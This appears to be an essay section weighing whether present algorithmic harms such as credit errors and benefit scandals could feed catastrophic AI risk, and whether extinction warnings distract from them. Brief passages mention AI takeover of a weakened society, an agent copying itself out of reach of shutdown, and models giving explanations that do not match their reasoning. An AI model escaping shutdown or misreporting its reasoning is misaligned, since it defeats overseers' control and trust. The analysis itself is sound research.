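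This is a thought experiment without probabilities, and much of its force comes from the final attack. Blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the earlier harms matter only if a healthy society would have recovered. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic also showed that a connected world can recover from a severe shock. The scenario does not include false credit files, and Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks of AI have existential implications.

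### Risk factors, polycrisis and disempowerment

AI could also matter as a risk factor, something that makes other catastrophes more likely or harder to survive. A standard example is a war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons even if it might not threaten humanity itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe how existing AI could contribute in this way to dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

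On Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's map, tension between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk they consider. AI's effect on relations between states and citizens affects only one, a lasting repressive regime, so they tentatively judge it to be of less concern. False benefit debts would be part of that effect, but the only part they looked at was surveillance, so we can't judge from their ranking how much such debts matter.

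Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, asks how harms might make one another worse. The model has three parts: AI causes several kinds of harm, their interaction does much more damage than the same harms would do separately, and the total is large enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe. The interaction happens mainly because some harms weaken society's ability to deal with others. Bales describes four ways this could happen:

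- Unemployment and inequality lead to unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and public patience.
- Rich people can buy protection from the harms, so they have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

The result could be an extreme concentration of power, or a society that has handed most important decisions to competing AI systems. It could also be an AI takeover, because a divided and exhausted society would be easier to overpower. Present harms could therefore make a decisive catastrophe more likely, though they could not cause one alone.

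Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately focuses on cases where things go badly. Bales acknowledges in a footnote that harms can also reduce one another, for example if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could develop gradually, even if no AI system seeks power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions lose a reason to look after people, and strikes and protests lose much of their force. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. In the most extreme case, people could no longer obtain what they need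 to survive.

Their argument comes closest to the benefit scandals when it discusses law. If AI systems draft, interpret and apply the rules, those rules may become too complex for people to use in their own defence. However, the danger comes from dependence on AI rather than from its errors. Even a perfectly accurate benefits system could add to disempowerment if it replaced officials who might have refused an unjust order, while an inaccurate one might add little if people could easily overturn its decisions.

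### From a wrong decision to a weaker society

The most plausible route from false debts to catastrophe has five steps. Software makes wrong decisions about many people, those people have no effective way to appeal, they lose trust in institutions, society comes to depend on systems that nobody can contest, and society becomes less able to respond to a crisis. The evidence gets weaker with each step.

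**Wrong decisions.** These have already happened on a large scale, as the unlawful claims against about 433,000 Australians show.

People who are harmed do not always have an appeal that works. Statewatch's *Netherlands* (2021) reproduces a BBC report that Dutch parents had "no means of redress". They could go to court, but until 2019 the highest court for such cases upheld the rule that was ruining them. Other appeals do work, and most people who disputed credit report errors in the FTC's study got at least one correction, although they had a researcher's help.

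The Dutch affair clearly damaged trust in government, but it is hard to say by how much. Kanne and Driessen (2021), in *Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties* ("Trust in government after three major issues"), surveyed 1,448 Dutch adults about six weeks after the government resigned over the affair. Of these, 71% said the affair had harmed their trust in government, but 53% still trusted the government a great deal or a fair amount. Respondents may also have misjudged what lowered their trust.

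Other events were pushing trust down at the same time. According to Curaçao Chronicle's *Much less confidence in Dutch politics after allowance scandal, stalling formation* (2021), the share of people who gave the government a passing grade fell from two thirds in October 2020 to 46% the following April. People often blamed the benefits affair, but also the stalled talks on forming a new government. Van der Heijden and Oberman found in *A longitudinal study of decreased trust during the corona pandemic* that trust in the government fell from 69% to 29% in the pandemic's first year and a half. Part of that fall probably reversed a jump in trust when the pandemic began. The Loop's *The Dutch government has been rocked by scandal* observed that the benefits affair had not visibly hurt Prime Minister Mark Rutte or his party in the polls.

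Trust in Dutch politics has stayed low since then. Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012* reports that 21% of people trusted politicians and 25% trusted parliament. People trust some other institutions much more. In 2025, 47% trusted civil servants, and Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low* reports that almost 80% had confidence in the courts, the police and health care in late 2022.

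In *Vertrouwen in de politiek* ("Trust in politics"), a research review for the Dutch parliament, van der Meer and den Ridder (2025) attribute the low trust since 2021 to several causes, including the benefits affair, damage from gas extraction in Groningen, slow progress on housing, and political infighting. They also report that, of the ways a government's own conduct affects trust, impartial treatment by its agencies matters by far the most, which makes it more likely that the affair did real damage. Dutch trust has always recovered so far, but they warn that it may not recover again unless politicians change how they work.

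Australia provides some evidence that trust can recover. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Headline results*, 62% of people trusted public services in 2025, two years after the Robodebt inquiry's report. This matched the pandemic peak. People whose trust had risen mostly mentioned their own experiences, such as shorter waits and more helpful staff. But a national average can hide lasting damage among those who were wronged. Research described in APS Reform's *Barriers and enablers to trust in Australian public services* found that distrust caused by Robodebt could spread to related services. In the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *The other cost of Robodebt*, the media scholar Terry Flew stresses the loss of trust among vulnerable people.

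Dependence on systems nobody can contest doesn't follow naturally from lost trust, because people who distrust a system have more reason to resist it. Kulveit and colleagues expect dependence to grow because automation is cheaper and faster, and because companies and states that refuse it may lose to those that adopt it. These pressures would exist even if every automated decision were correct. People already find it hard to avoid credit files, but a society that cannot contest its systems at all is still a prediction.

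Algorithmic harms that reduce public trust could weaken the response to a later crisis. Van der Meer and den Ridder report that people who trust the government are more likely to follow its policies, including COVID-19 measures, even when they disagree with them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that quarantines and vaccination campaigns depend on public trust. But trust in doctors may matter more in a pandemic than trust in parliament, and the benefits affair does not seem to have destroyed people's trust in doctors.

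Low trust can also have good effects. Van der Meer and den Ridder cite unpublished studies suggesting that falling trust raises the risk of democratic decline but makes institutional reform more likely. Recent Dutch research found no sign that distrustful people are more inclined to support authoritarian leaders.

### How the probabilities combine

Suppose that each of the five links has a 30% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then

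0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243, or about 0.24%.

A chain can therefore be improbable even when each step seems fairly plausible. Treating wrong decisions as certain, because they have already happened, raises the result from 0.24% to 0.81%. Both figures are the probability of a weakened society, not of a catastrophe. If such a society had a one in ten chance of meeting a shock that destroyed it, the probability of catastrophe would be 0.024%, based on the original 0.24%.

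However, there may be many routes to the same outcome. Twenty independent routes, each with a 0.24% chance, would together have a nearly 5% chance of producing it. This is the best mathematical argument for taking accumulative risk seriously, but each harm would account for only a small share of the total.

Multiplying 30% by itself also gives the wrong answer if the links share a cause. Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments and companies deploy AI hastily and with little accountability. If they do, each link has an 80% chance of holding, and if they don't, about 8.6%. Each link still has an overall chance of 30%, because

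0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.086 ≈ 0.3.

But the chance that all five hold is now

0.3 × 0.8⁵ + 0.7 × 0.086⁵ ≈ 0.098, or 9.8%.

That is about 40 times the earlier figure. The links tend to occur together, so once one occurs, the others are much more likely.

In this example, haste and weak accountability produce both the false debts and the poor response to a crisis, so the higher figure does not mean that false debts cause the later problems. Correcting every false debt would leave the chance of a poor response at 30%. If false debts did cause the later problems, correcting them would lower that chance.

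The benefit scandals fit the shared-cause explanation quite well. In Erasmus Magazine's *The benefits affair is also the consequence of a societal trend* (2021), the public administration scholar Martijn van der Steen says that managers, ministers and even members of parliament pushed for a tough approach to fraud. If similar political pressure leads a government to give AI agents too much authority, the earlier scandals will have been a warning of that mistake but not necessarily a cause of it.

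### Decades of errors without a collapse

Credit files already contained errors before Congress acted in 1970, and no society has collapsed because of them since. That record is strong evidence against a large yearly risk but very weak evidence against a small one. If the errors had a 5% chance of causing a collapse each year, the chance of getting through the 56 years to 2026 without one would have been about 6%. If the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, it would have been about 95%.

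A more serious objection is that credit errors may not accumulate. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the build-up of greenhouse gases, but disputes remove false entries from credit files, and most unpaid debts come off after about seven years. Suppose a million new false entries appear each year and a quarter of all entries that are false disappear. The total stops growing at four million, because a quarter of four million is one million. If only a tenth disappear each year, the total levels off at ten million. Weak enforcement can therefore make the problem much worse without making it grow forever. However, someone who lost a home because of an error may suffer long after the entry has gone.

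Jedlička (2026) makes a similar criticism of the wider theory in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes risks grow but leave out feedback that holds them back. In their scenarios, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. But disruptive technology has often met organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812 to the writers who went on strike in 2023 for limits on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

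This criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice the problem and stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and opinion, and that states with AI-powered police could prevent effective protest. Neither argument shows that resistance would fail. In Australia and the Netherlands, claimants, courts and inquiries eventually forced governments to change course. But Jedlička does not find resistance entirely reassuring, because conflict over AI could itself cause major disruption before the most advanced systems arrive.

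The scandals also show how slow correction can be. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) dates the wrongful treatment of parents from 2004 to 2019. During that affair, social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, a harm that later payments cannot undo. An inquiry does not guarantee lasting change either. The head of the Robodebt inquiry warned, in text reproduced by Tasmanian Times, that preventing a repeat would depend on the will of the government of the day.

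Slow correction becomes more dangerous as decisions speed up. A fault that takes four years to correct would affect about 80,000 files at the pace of Australia's old manual checks, and over four million at Robodebt's busiest pace.

Growing dependence on automation could make errors even harder to correct. Australia could stop using averages because its officials still knew how to check a debt against payslips. If an agency had dismissed those officials and nobody fully understood its software, it might be unable to comply quickly with a similar court ruling without stopping all payments. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on recoveries from past failures, but it is a stronger argument for keeping a manual alternative than for expecting collapse.

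### Harms that fit the accumulative account better

A harm is more likely to contribute to a catastrophe if it damages something that society needs in an emergency, makes other harms worse, and is hard to reverse. Several present harms meet these conditions better than credit errors do:

| Present harm | What it could weaken | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Agreement on facts, and cooperation in a pandemic | Its effect on elections had probably been small up to early 2025, according to Bales |
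| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Hospitals, power grids and peace between states | AI may help defenders as much as attackers |
| Job losses from automation | Incomes, tax revenue and workers' bargaining power | New kinds of work may replace the old |
| Mass surveillance | Protest and political opposition | It leads mainly to one kind of catastrophe, lasting repression |
| Unfair benefit decisions | Trust in the state and the ability to challenge it | Courts and inquiries have corrected some of the worst cases |
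| Credit report errors | One person's access to loans, homes and jobs | Victims are scattered and most errors can be corrected |

Cyberattacks are perhaps the clearest case, because they can directly disable services that people need in a crisis. Bales cites the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, which cost £92 million and did not involve advanced AI. In early 2025 Bales called language models' hacking abilities rudimentary. That judgement is now out of date, because a frontier model has since found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

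Job losses are central to the theory of gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which AI displaces workers until people cannot afford basic necessities. That would affect whole populations at once, and appealing individual decisions would not help.

Benefit systems fall in between. They rarely threaten essential services, but they can convince millions of people that the state will not listen to them. Credit errors could contribute to inequality, and so to the unrest that Bales describes, especially when one false record leads many lenders to reject the same person. But the victims usually don't know one another and have different complaints against different companies, so it is hard to see how their losses would grow into a revolt or leave a country unable to deal with a pandemic.

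## Whether concern about one risk draws attention and money from the other

Even if false debts don't make a catastrophe more likely, the two risks could still compete for the same attention and money. Critics of the 2023 extinction statement said it distracted people from harms that were already happening. Testing that claim means comparing what happened with what would have happened without such warnings. Present harms may well get too little attention, but that alone doesn't show that the warnings caused this.

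The claim also differs according to who is supposed to be distracted:

- Members of the public are distracted if reading about extinction makes them care less about, say, biased lending.
- A research field is distracted if its scientists or grants move from present harms to catastrophic risk.
- An institution is distracted if concern about catastrophe leads a government or charity to do less about present harms.

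We can infer little about agencies from evidence about voters, because an agency with a fixed budget has to choose between risks, while a voter can worry about all of them at once.

### How extinction headlines affect readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

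Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on the average rating. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
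| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the figures for immediate harm should be negative. Five of the six are positive, although only one is clearly different from zero.

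The exception is in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This result deserves some weight because its p-value after the correction was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But the third study, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check the earlier results, found a small change in the opposite direction. Its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of 0.1 or 0.2 points is still quite possible, but one of 0.4 looks unlikely.

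In the third study, participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two as about equal in impact.

These experiments measured opinions after a single set of headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, whereas an editor has to choose which stories go on the front page. Hoes put the finding cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The experiments are good evidence against a large, immediate effect on the public, but they did not test editors, donors or ministers.

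### Which warnings people find compelling

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about existential risk were the least compelling overall of six themes. The other five were jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health and inequality. They tested 18 messages, three on each theme, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked fourth.

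The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction risk seriously and want the public to demand stricter rules, so they had little reason to want warnings about extinction to fail. But they also argue in their paper for campaigning on everyday concerns, and the result supports that strategy.

People may call one message more compelling than another without being willing to sign a petition, and the test didn't measure whether any message changed what people did. If few people find extinction messages compelling, those messages are probably less able to draw attention away from anything else.

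The test is not very encouraging for campaigners on credit errors either. Inequality, probably the theme closest to unfair lending, was among the three weakest of the six. People responded to particular present harms, and no theme was about false records.

Trippenbach and colleagues also report Seismic's June 2025 poll of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of those polled, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60% in various polls. Yet people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. On these figures, other issues seem to draw more attention away from both kinds of AI risk than either kind draws from the other.

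### Separate research fields

The research evidence is mostly about how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. Roytburg and Miller found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. They could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher through a chain of co-authors within five steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

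They call the connections fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the share is still about 53% when the labels are shuffled, so most of that concentration seems to come from how AI researchers collaborate in general rather than from the quarrel between safety and ethics.

For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety to see how each field treats the other. They had a language model score all but 19 of the papers on how far each engaged with the other field's arguments and combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% of the scored papers as "disengagement". Of the remaining 163, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 rejected the other field's framing. Three-quarters of ethics papers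 and 60% of safety papers never mentioned the other field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score can't show that anyone refused. A paper on making an image classifier robust to noise would score low because ethics never came up, so the 95.4% is better read as a measure of specialisation.

Neither study shows that either field has lost anything to the other. Suppose that safety and ethics researchers each publish 100 papers a year, and that both groups grow until they publish 300, without sharing any authors. The fields are separate, but neither has lost anything. Now suppose that ten researchers who write all their papers together switch from studying bias to studying deceptive AI. Research on bias has lost ten people, even though they all still work together.

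Detecting displacement would require following researchers and grants over time and estimating where they would have gone without the extinction debate. *Bridging the Gap* explicitly leaves funding out. Roytburg and Miller's sample contains almost equal numbers of papers that used only ethics keywords (2,959) and only safety keywords (2,874), so safety research has not driven ethics research out of the main conferences. But these totals don't show how many ethics papers there would otherwise have been.

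### Laws and donations after the 2023 warnings

On institutions, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies partly on a test by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance. In late 2023, he checked whether present harms had lost attention or money since that spring's warnings about existential risk.

The policy evidence is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. But at the UK's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions about risks were about subjects related to existential risk. The organisers explained that countries and existing international bodies were better placed to handle the other harms.

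Donations to groups working on present harms had gone up. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The foundation's yearly support for the DAIR Institute, whose founder had criticised the open letter that March, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000.

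Grunewald also compared Google searches. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and those for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Most of the other links were too small to distinguish from zero. Even these two results are weak evidence, because they depend on the unlikely assumption that nothing except general interest in AI affected both kinds of search.

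The grants are easier to interpret, but they don't show how much groups working on present harms would have received without the warnings. Suppose donations to these groups rise from $10 million to $12 million after the warnings. The warnings cost the groups $3 million if donations would otherwise have reached $15 million, but brought in an extra $1 million if they would have reached only $11 million. ChatGPT had increased interest in almost everything to do with AI, so one would expect donations to rise even if there was some distraction. Foundations also take months to approve grants. Grunewald's figures make an immediate collapse in support very unlikely, but they can't rule out slower growth.

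Some critics have changed their minds about the distraction argument. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for challenging exaggerated claims about AI, has said publicly that he was wrong about it. He now thinks the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's political work, even though they were unwilling to cooperate.

### The UK institute that dropped bias

The best evidence that concern about one risk can draw an institution's attention from another comes from Britain. The government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* quotes Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, as saying that the institute would explore risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK Government's *Tackling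 AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, denied that much had changed. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, he wrote that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (Kyle, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the department was dealing with bias in other ways, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination.

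So a public body explicitly dropped bias to concentrate on risks that ministers considered more serious. That looks like distraction, or at least a deliberate choice of one over the other. But Kyle gave no figures for staff or money moved away from bias, and it is unclear how much the institute had been working on it. The alternative was also mainly risks other than extinction. Kyle did warn in his letter that AI models themselves might become a source of danger, but he put more emphasis on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images, which is a present harm.

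Sunak's government created the institute while preparing for a summit that was largely about extreme risks. Without concern about those risks, there might have been no institute, and so no work on bias for it to drop. If so, that concern first expanded what the government promised to do about bias and later helped to shrink it. The *International AI Safety Report*, which came out of the same summit, followed a similar course when it narrowed its scope in 2026.

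### Why US credit enforcement shrank

People with false debts on their credit reports have been harmed much more by the CFPB's retreat since 2025 than by anything that happened in Britain. If warnings about extinction had caused that retreat, that would strongly support the claim that such warnings distract from present-day harms.

However, the campaign against the CFPB began long before the dispute over AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Trump administration took office wanting to close the agency, which had already survived industry anger, Republican opposition and years of legal challenges. According to American Banker's *How the Trump administration has neutralized the CFPB*, under an April 2025 memo, the agency would shift resources away from work that the states could do. The next month, its acting director ordered staff to withdraw more than 70 guidance documents,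 citing the president's mandate to deregulate and reduce costs for businesses.

The CFPB closed about 40% of its pending investigations, and its *2025 Enforcement lookback* gives reasons unrelated to the risk of an AI catastrophe. The agency now favours cases of actual fraud with identifiable victims. It also follows an executive order against "disparate impact" claims, which allege that a practice harms one group more than another and do not require proof of intent.

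Officials may have had motives they did not state. But distraction could explain the cuts only if the extinction debate had drawn staff, money or political interest away from the agency, and there is no sign that it did. The administration cut staff instead of moving them to AI safety. The cuts would almost certainly have happened even if nobody had signed the extinction statement.

The National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* lists violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, including those by furnishers, among the CFPB's current enforcement priorities. But the agency hardly ever brings a new case, so the listing does little for people like Rebecca Sheppard.

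### The weakest premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
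2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. Against the second, they argue that attention is not always zero-sum, since rules for current systems may also reduce future risks. They concede that some trade-offs are possible, and the second premise is quite reasonable when budgets are fixed.

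The first premise is weaker because it requires talk of extinction to have caused four separate things. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the growth of investment in generative AI, which rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Executives have long dominated debates about regulating their own industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

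Some of Swoboda and colleagues' evidence is weaker than the rest. They argue that companies don't steer discussion towards the future, and note that Google's chief executive called biased outputs from the company's image generator unacceptable. They also cite a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety. Neither example shows what executives say to legislators, and the heads of three leading AI companies did sign the extinction statement. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause.

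The British case gives some support to a more modest claim, that concern about extreme risks has sometimes led an institution to do less about bias. That claim would not justify telling people to stop discussing extinction, because the same concern may also have brought new money and staff into AI policy.

### Whether present harms crowd out catastrophic risk

The opposite complaint, that talk of bias, jobs and chatbots leaves too little room for preventing a catastrophe, needs the same kind of evidence. Hoes and Gilardi had a group that read only about immediate risks, but their test of the distraction claim concerns the extinction headlines. The effect may not be the same in both directions.

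The message test doesn't settle the matter either. Messages about jobs beat messages about extinction, but hearing about jobs may not have made anyone less worried about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday concerns will instead build support for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news stories linked suicides to chatbots. This suggests that a present harm can increase interest in regulating AI generally. But parents worried about chatbots may be satisfied with a law on chatbots, which would do little to control a frontier agent.

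Among researchers, open hostility is more common on the ethics side. According to *Bridging the Gap*, 26 ethics papers (1.48%) reject the other field's framing outright, compared with six safety papers (0.34%). These are too few to suggest that either field's criticism has drawn many researchers or grants away from the other.

Newsom's veto is perhaps the best institutional example. He objected partly because the bill focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive, an objection that a critic of extinction warnings might share. He used concern about other AI risks as a reason to reject a law against catastrophic ones, much as British ministers cited more serious risks as a reason to drop bias.

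But Newsom also worried about burdening California's AI companies, the British government presented its changes as part of a plan for economic growth, and the CFPB's leaders wanted to cut costs for business. The wish to help business is at least as plausible an explanation for all three decisions as competition between the two kinds of risk.

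## Whether remedies for present harms also work for advanced AI

Work on present harms could help reduce catastrophic risk even if those harms never lead to a catastrophe. A country that has learned to audit credit scores may already have some of the laws, methods and trained people it needs to audit frontier AI. The best way to test this practical form of the gateway claim is to examine each remedy separately.

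### The argument for shared rules

Law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that nobody has to choose between addressing present harms and addressing catastrophic risks. They say legislators can amend an existing AI law to deal with a new threat instead of starting again. One of their examples is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It can show whether a model produces abuse, but also how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. They think fear of catastrophe can in turn help with present harms, by bringing votes and money to rules that also deal with discrimination.

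Legislators can easily extend or delay an existing law, and the EU did both when it amended its AI Act in July 2026. The amendment banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and gave the EU's AI Office stronger powers, but it also delayed the Act's duties for credit scoring by 16 months.

A bigger weakness is that the professors' examples mostly concern AI models and the companies that build them. Testers might well learn something about frontier models from red teaming a bank's chatbot, but they would have learned nothing about containing a rogue agent from adding birth dates to TransUnion's name check.

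AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on automated decisions, is more sceptical. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, accept that work on present accountability and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They think this fails when people rank existential risk as categorically more important, because no violation of rights today can outweigh even a 1% chance of extinction multiplied by an almost endless number of future people. AlgorithmWatch would start from rights instead, and is developing ways to assess a system's effects on them with input from a wide range of people.

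The objection is strong against a funder who reasons like that, since such a funder would never pay for credit disputes. It is weaker against sharing tools, because an audit method works equally well whichever risk its funder ranks first. Shulman and Thornley's case for reducing catastrophic risk also gives no weight to future generations. Loi and colleagues themselves end close to the gateway claim, hoping that today's decisions will leave behind "institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives".

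### Notice and reasons

A US lender that refuses an application must give its main reasons and, if it relied on a credit report, name the bureau that supplied it. Giving reasons is easy when the lender uses a scorecard. The evidence that such notices help people challenge errors is mostly indirect. Sergio Ramirez could sue TransUnion because a car dealer told him about the terrorist alert on his credit report. The notices sent under Australia's Robodebt scheme left out the debt calculation, which hid its flaw from recipients.

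The EU's Court of Justice has strengthened this remedy in two rulings. In the first, from December 2023, a lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. But lenders often cannot explain a bureau's score, so the applicant could not get an explanation from either. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The bureau then needs a specific legal ground for calculating the score, and the applicant can usually demand that a human look at the case.

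The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, came in February 2025. A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court said she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the firm had actually used her data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. For one of Poretschkin's scorecards, a suitable explanation would be that the score would have been 42 points higher without the reported 90-day delay.

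The reasoning in the SCHUFA case could be useful for advanced AI because it makes the producer of an output responsible when others rely on it, and a few AI companies supply models to thousands of other firms. Individual explanations are much less useful. If an AI agent attacked a power grid, there would be no rejected applicant to notify. A language model can also give a plausible explanation that does not match how it reached its answer. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits of frontier AI, thinks it is getting harder to understand why the most powerful models do what they do.

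### Access and correction

Correcting errors has some of the best evidence of any remedy in credit. In the FTC's study, most people who filed disputes got at least one change to their credit report, though they had a researcher's help. The equivalent in benefits is cancelling wrongful debts and refunding the money, as Australia and Michigan eventually did.

A credit bureau can delete an account entry from a credit report in seconds, but a language model has no single entry to delete because what it learned in training is spread across billions of numbers, called weights. Its developer can block certain answers or retrain the model, but neither is as reliable as deleting an entry from a file. Some losses are also permanent, such as the theft of a model's weights, because no later correction can retrieve the stolen copy.

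The nearest equivalent for a running system is to switch it off. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A shutdown could limit the damage from an agent that people catch in time, but it would not undo damage already done or stop an agent that has copied itself somewhere the company cannot reach.

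### Human review

Many laws rely on a human reviewer to catch the software's mistakes. Experiments suggest that people are not very good at it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. When an automated aid failed to flag an event, students who had the aid missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice when correct instruments contradicted it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was more accurate.

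Review can create more errors than it corrects. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches 40% of the wrong ones, and mistakenly overturns 3% of the right ones. That corrects 200 errors but creates 285, so the total rises from 500 to 585. If the reviewer instead checks only 1,000 decisions that people have complained about, 400 of which are wrong, the same rates of success and error mean 160 errors corrected and 18 created. Reviewers are more useful for appeals than for routine checks because the people affected have already picked out likely mistakes.

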